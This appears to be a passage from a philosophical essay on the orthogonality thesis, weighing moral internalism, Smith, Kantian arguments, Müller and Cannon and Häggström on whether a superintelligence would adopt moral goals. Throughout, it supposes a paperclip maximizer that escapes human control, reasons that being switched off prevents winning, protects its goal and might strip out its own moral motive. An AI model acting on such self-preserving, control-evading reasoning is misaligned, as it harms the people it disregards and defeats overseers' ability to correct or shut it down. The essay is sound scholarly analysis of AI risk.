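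Arbital's better argument is that a paperclip maximizer could ignore morality without making any mistake about the physical world, whereas one that thought 2 + 2 = 5 would make mistakes about how much wire it had. It needs to know which plan would produce the most paperclips, and it can work that out without considering what it ought to do. It need not think that human life is worthless to take a person apart for raw materials, because it doesn't choose its actions by what is valuable.

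In *The Meaning of Right*, from July 2008, Yudkowsky argues that "right" refers to a fixed standard, so morality is not a matter of taste. The standard covers whether people survive, are happy and control their own lives, along with many other things that nobody can list in full. If a pill made him want to kill people, he might kill them, but it would still be wrong. *Morality as Fixed Computation* compares a calculator that works out 2 + 3 with one that works out what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so that any answer the second displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks moral reasoning is like the first calculator, because wanting something does not make it right.

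An agent can understand a standard without pursuing it. Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* describes creatures who care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles but cannot say what makes a heap correct. A human reader can work out that the correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles. She can then tell the creatures that a heap of 91 is incorrect, since 91 is 7 times 13, and still have no desire to fix it. A paperclip maximizer could relate to morality in the same way. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky says that it really is better to do what is right than to make paperclips, and that the maximizer's choice is unjustified. But the maximizer chooses between possible changes to itself according to which leads to more paperclips, whether or not that change is justified.

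So Yudkowsky accepts that there are moral truths and that the maximizer could know them, but he denies premise 3. He still accepts that moral arguments can persuade people, since he expects psychologically normal humans to share much of the same standard. He rejects the view that what is right must motivate every being that understands it, which Arbital calls "universalist moral internalism".

An internalist can reply, as Hare did about the amoralist, that the maximizer does not really understand the word "wrong". Arbital answers that this would not make the maximizer any less capable. It could still predict with extreme accuracy what people would say and think about morality, and still build whatever it wanted. The internalist may be right that real moral understanding requires motivation. If so, a machine with no moral motive has not found the moral facts in the relevant sense. Premise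 3 then stands, but the critic has to defend premise 2 by showing that intelligence would bring this richer kind of understanding.

Realists can accept Yudkowsky's reply without accepting his account of what "right" means. Brink, for example, combined moral realism with externalism, and someone who shares his view can say that the maximizer knows an objective moral fact but has no desire to act on it.

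It is less clear whether Yudkowsky's own view is a kind of moral realism. He thinks that some moral claims are true and would stay true if everyone's desires changed, and he writes in *By Which It May Be Judged* that this is not moral anti-realism. But he also thinks the standard that "right" refers to comes from human minds, and he says he cannot offer readers a source of morality outside humanity. A robust realist might say that this makes morality depend on human attitudes. Yudkowsky has also declined to call himself a moral realist, in a discussion where he used the term for the view that some facts would motivate any mind that knew them.

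So two philosophers who agreed completely with Yudkowsky could reasonably give opposite answers about moral realism on the PhilPapers survey. The one who chose realism would be part of the 62% majority but still reject premise 3.

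## Internalist counter-replies and how well they succeed

Internalists can reply that the indifferent paperclip maximizer uses moral words without making moral judgments, as Hare said of the amoralist. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, argues that apparent amoralists give philosophers no reason to reject or even modify internalism.

### Talking about morality without judging

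Dung accepts, for the sake of argument, that every sincere moral judgment motivates, but replies that this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what such judgments cause. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist concludes that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong. Dung remarks that this "is not comforting." Similarly, if a band's followers decide that only people who go to every concert are true fans, the band won't sell any more tickets, and fewer people will count as true fans.

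This reply works very well against some internalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral motivation describes a view, much like the rule about fans, on which a belief counts as moral only if motivation accompanies it, wherever the motivation comes from. But other internalists think that moral understanding itself produces the motivation. Some virtue theorists, for example, hold that a person who fully understood her situation and how to live would necessarily want to do the right thing, so someone who lacks that motivation doesn't fully understand.

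Dung says that on all the internalist accounts he discusses, an amoralist's failure to make real moral judgments has nothing to do with intelligence. That seems too quick as an answer to the virtue theorists, because if the maximizer has failed to understand something, more intelligence might help. But the critic would still have to show that intelligence brings this kind of understanding, and a machine can apparently predict people and build factories without it.

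Some evidence against internalism also comes from people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Adina Roskies calls these patients a "walking counterexample" to internalism. They do well on intelligence tests and make normal moral claims, but they often fail to act on them, and their skin does not show the usual response to emotionally charged stimuli. Internalists reply that the patients lack moral concepts, or that they are motivated after all. If the patients merely lack moral concepts, they still show that normal intelligence and fluent moral talk can occur without moral motivation, which is what matters for AI, but they do not show this if they are motivated.

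Some internalists have weakened their view so much that it no longer helps the critic. Suppose a woman spends 20 years helping the poor, decides she has done enough, and loses all motivation to continue, though she still thinks she ought to. "Deferred" internalists count her judgment as sincere because it is connected to earlier judgments that did motivate her. On a communal version, it is enough that such beliefs motivate people in her community. If a machine that learned moral language from humans belonged to their community in this sense, it could make real moral judgments without being motivated by them at all.

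### Smith's argument from changes of mind

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) contains one of the main arguments for internalism. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and protests outside a clinic, but Thomson then persuades her that it is permissible. If Jones is a good and strong-willed person, we would expect her to stop protesting. Internalists can easily explain this because, on their view, her new judgment brings new motivation with it.

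Externalists need to add a desire, and Smith thinks the only one that would work is a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He objects that good people are not motivated this way. Ana drives her friend to the airport because she cares about her friend. If she cared only about doing the right thing, and driving her friend happened to be it, she would have what Smith calls "a fetish or moral vice".

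The Stanford Encyclopedia reports several externalist answers. David Copp suggests that a good person may simply be disposed to want whatever she judges to be right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir defends the desire to be moral, but denies that it has to be the only thing a good person cares about. That desire might lead Ana from judging that she should help her friend to wanting to help, and she could then go on wanting to help for its own sake. These answers seem good enough to leave the argument inconclusive.

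Even if Smith is right about Jones, his argument concerns good and strong-willed people, and a paperclip maximizer is not one of them. His internalism is conditional, meaning that moral judgments are guaranteed to motivate only agents who meet some condition. In *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, Eggers lists the most popular conditions as being psychologically normal, practically rational or virtuous, though Eggers thinks philosophers gave up the unconditional view too soon. We can't assume that a superintelligence would be psychologically normal or virtuous, so the critic has to rely on practical rationality. But if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, this form of internalism is trivial, as Roskies points out. It would then not help predict what a superintelligence will want.

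In his more ambitious 1994 account of rationality, Smith argued that all possible beings would have the same basic desires if their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. A critic of the orthogonality thesis needs almost exactly this claim.

However, Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, says that his argument for this convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who consider each other's premises and make their own views as coherent as they can. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks roughly that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another. Smith would already have to know which moral view was true to say which of them had reasoned from bad premises, so he could not show that ideal reasoners would agree.

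Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. He thinks a good agent is one that reliably does what it has reason to do, just as a good parasite is one that is good at living off its host. But an agent's later desires may conflict with its present ones, and other agents may get in its way. An agent would be more reliable if it and all other ideal agents wanted everyone to be able to pursue their goals, and wanted not to interfere with them. Smith concludes that agents who lack these desires are open to criticism, and that all possible reflective agents have the same moral obligations.

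This argument seems less persuasive for a superintelligence than for people. A paperclip maximizer can already keep its later desires in line with its present ones by protecting its goal. It might also be too powerful for anyone to interfere with. Smith thinks power is fragile protection because a dominant agent could easily have been weaker than its rivals, but this is less obvious if the agent is vastly more intelligent than they are.

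In any case, the argument shows at most that the maximizer is far from an ideal agent. Smith ranks agents from best to worst, and an agent in his ranking could be excellent at getting what it wants but lack an ideal agent's concern for others. A superintelligence could therefore be instrumentally rational without being rational in his fuller sense.

### Whether reason itself sets ends

The Kantian view of reason would support the convergence claim more directly. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, summarize Kant as holding that more rational or intelligent beings understand better what is moral and are more motivated to do it. Hume denied this. For a discussion of the disagreement, Müller and Cannon refer readers to David Chalmers's 2010 analysis of the singularity, the point at which AI becomes superintelligent.

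Christine Korsgaard, a prominent modern Kantian, shares the error theorist J. L. Mackie's doubt that there are objective values that would motivate anyone who became aware of them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she thinks the world does contain things that can tell us what to do and make us do it, namely people and other animals. Her broader argument is roughly that a reflective agent can't act on a desire without treating it as a reason. In doing so, the agent values its own capacity to choose ends, and it can't consistently value this capacity in itself but not in others. If this argument works, it leads to something like the convergence claim without robust moral realism, so the survey's realist majority would matter less.

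A paperclip maximizer could resist both steps. It might carry out the plan that produces the most paperclips without asking whether its desire for paperclips is a good reason to act. It might also value its own ability to choose only because that ability leads to more paperclips. It would then have no reason to value the same ability in people, because they are much worse at making paperclips.

A Kantian can call such a machine irrational, but Bostrom's thesis allows for that. To refute the thesis, the Kantian would have to show that nothing could be that capable without being rational in Kant's sense. As Müller and Cannon note, Chalmers grants that a superintelligence with purely instrumental abilities is possible. Even Smith, who accepts something close to Kant's moral conclusion, says he does not understand Kant's argument well enough to evaluate it.

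### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon also have an objection that does not depend on Kant. They say the standard argument for existential risk from AI has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think each premise is true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. An AI that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, whereas the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence. If they are right, the two premises don't establish that AI poses an existential risk.

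Müller and Cannon illustrate this with game-playing programs. A chess program can beat any human but is no threat, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think about more than the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could realize this could not also realize that some things are more important than winning. It seems arbitrary to them to allow the first thought but not the second.

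Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it might sometimes do so, but it would judge any alternative by its present goal. This makes the line between the two thoughts less arbitrary, because the thought about being turned off helps the machine to win and the thought about more important things does not.

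Müller and Cannon's other examples fit this reply well. They describe an adult who lets a child win at chess and a general who gives up a battle. But the adult wants the child to enjoy the game, and the general wants to win the war, so each gives up a lesser goal for a more important one. Müller and Cannon also say that people often reflect on their goals when those goals conflict, but a machine with a single final goal would never have that reason. Many AI systems might have several goals, however, and reflection could change their priorities a great deal.

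Müller and Cannon briefly consider whether an AI could have moral insight but no moral motivation. They say such an AI might lack motivation altogether, and ask whether it would then be dangerous. But a paperclip maximizer without moral motivation would still be strongly motivated to make paperclips.

The reply would mostly fail if Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order held, but the Tall Order requires realism, moral knowledge and an internalism strong enough to compel action. Without moral knowledge, a machine might never discover that killing is wrong, and if the internalism were false, it might discover this and kill anyway.

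Häggström also admits to some circularity. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer could not work out that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason could not have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. But this answer assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which would be false if the three conditions held.

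Häggström also describes an intermediate possibility, which Armstrong suggested to him. Machines that reflect on their goals might end up with one of a limited number of final goals, instead of keeping almost any goal or all arriving at the same one. Builders would then have to make sure that a machine started close enough to a good goal to reach it.

### Whether moral ability brings moral goals

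Another argument against the orthogonality thesis is that moral reasoning and general intelligence depend on each other. Dung mentions Railton's suggestion that the two share a common basis, which draws on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. He also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great 20th-century scientists supported the Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg was arguably an exception. Aaronson's observation is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight, since some of the scientists who opposed the Nazis, including Einstein, were also persecuted by them.

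Dung's main answer is that skill in moral reasoning is an ability, while the orthogonality thesis is about goals. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and still not care about acting on their conclusions. It would usually have no reason to start caring either, since that would not serve its present goal.

But people do sometimes revise their final goals. Dung suggests that humans' real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. He also says that humans and AI systems may be different. The second answer is more convincing, because people seem to care about many things for their own sake, such as justice or their religion, and these concerns can change.

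Dung thinks a critic has to show that an agent must have particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He sees some evidence against such a requirement in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize some reward. Engineers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become excellent at getting it, even if this means steering in circles forever in a video game. But he leaves open whether the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs could also develop under almost any reward.

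Two recent papers argue that language models already cast doubt on the thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that these models absorb human values as they learn to imitate human arguments, and that because they select answers likely to satisfy users, their answers typically have to be both correct and good. It concludes that knowledge and values are not orthogonal in language models, and that this allows them to avoid the paperclip scenario. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on 783 works of science fiction, says that a model's grasp of ethics and human intentions "appears to be challenging" the thesis.

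The second paper's evidence is about understanding, which Dung already grants. The first paper's argument is better because it concerns how models select their answers. It gives some reason to expect good behaviour from systems that learn from human writing and users' approval. But it does not rule out a system with the same knowledge and different goals, especially if its builders later trained it with a different reward.

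Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, doubts that current language models reason morally, because they predict the next word and do not work out for themselves which principles to follow. That seems a weak reason, since a system that predicts the next word could also work out its own principles. But Lu also treats moral reasoning and the intention to do what is right as separate capacities, so a future AI might have the first without the second.

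### How strong moral motivation would have to be

If internalism is true of machines, a superintelligence that judges killing to be wrong has some motivation not to kill. Under premise 4, this motivation prevails over its other goals, but hardly any internalists claim that. Even what the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "strong" internalism requires only that some moral motivation always be present, however weak, and allows self-interest to override it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping what morality requires produces overriding motivation.

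The critic needs that stronger view to be true of every sufficiently intelligent agent. Its best-known defender is Plato, at least as Mackie interprets him. In the *Republic*, people can trust philosopher-kings with unlimited power because anyone who knows what is good will pursue it, whatever else she wants. Mackie, an opponent of moral realism, stated this view more clearly than any other modern philosopher. He agreed that objective values would have to motivate people in this way, but he thought this was a reason to doubt that they exist.

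A critic could instead claim only that moral motivation prevails in an ideally rational agent. This claim is easier to defend, since one can define an ideally rational agent as one that does what it has most reason to do. But the critic then has to show that a superintelligence would be ideally rational in this sense, and Smith and the Kantians have not shown this.

A paperclip maximizer with a weak moral motivation might even try to get rid of it. Judged by both motives together, many more paperclips could outweigh the loss of the weaker motive. If internalism is true, the maximizer would also have to stop making moral judgments, but it could still predict the ones people make.

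Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill", much like the pill Gandhi would refuse, that would make people stop caring about babies. People with a moral sense would think they had to refuse it, even if they were certain that taking it would have no consequences for them. A superintelligence that cared mainly about morality would presumably refuse it too, but one that cared only slightly might take it.

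Even weak moral motivation could save people's lives if the machine had to give up very little to spare them. Häggström quotes a compromise that Bostrom proposed in case the right thing to do is to fill the universe with pleasure. Humans would keep the Milky Way, which would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. A paperclip maximizer with a faint moral motive might accept a similar arrangement and give up about one hundred-billionth of its paperclips. It would not be pursuing what is morally right, so this does not support the convergence claim, but it is a reason to think internalism could make superintelligence less dangerous. However, internalism sets no minimum strength for the motive, and while people could still switch the machine off, it might lose nearly all of its paperclips by sparing them.
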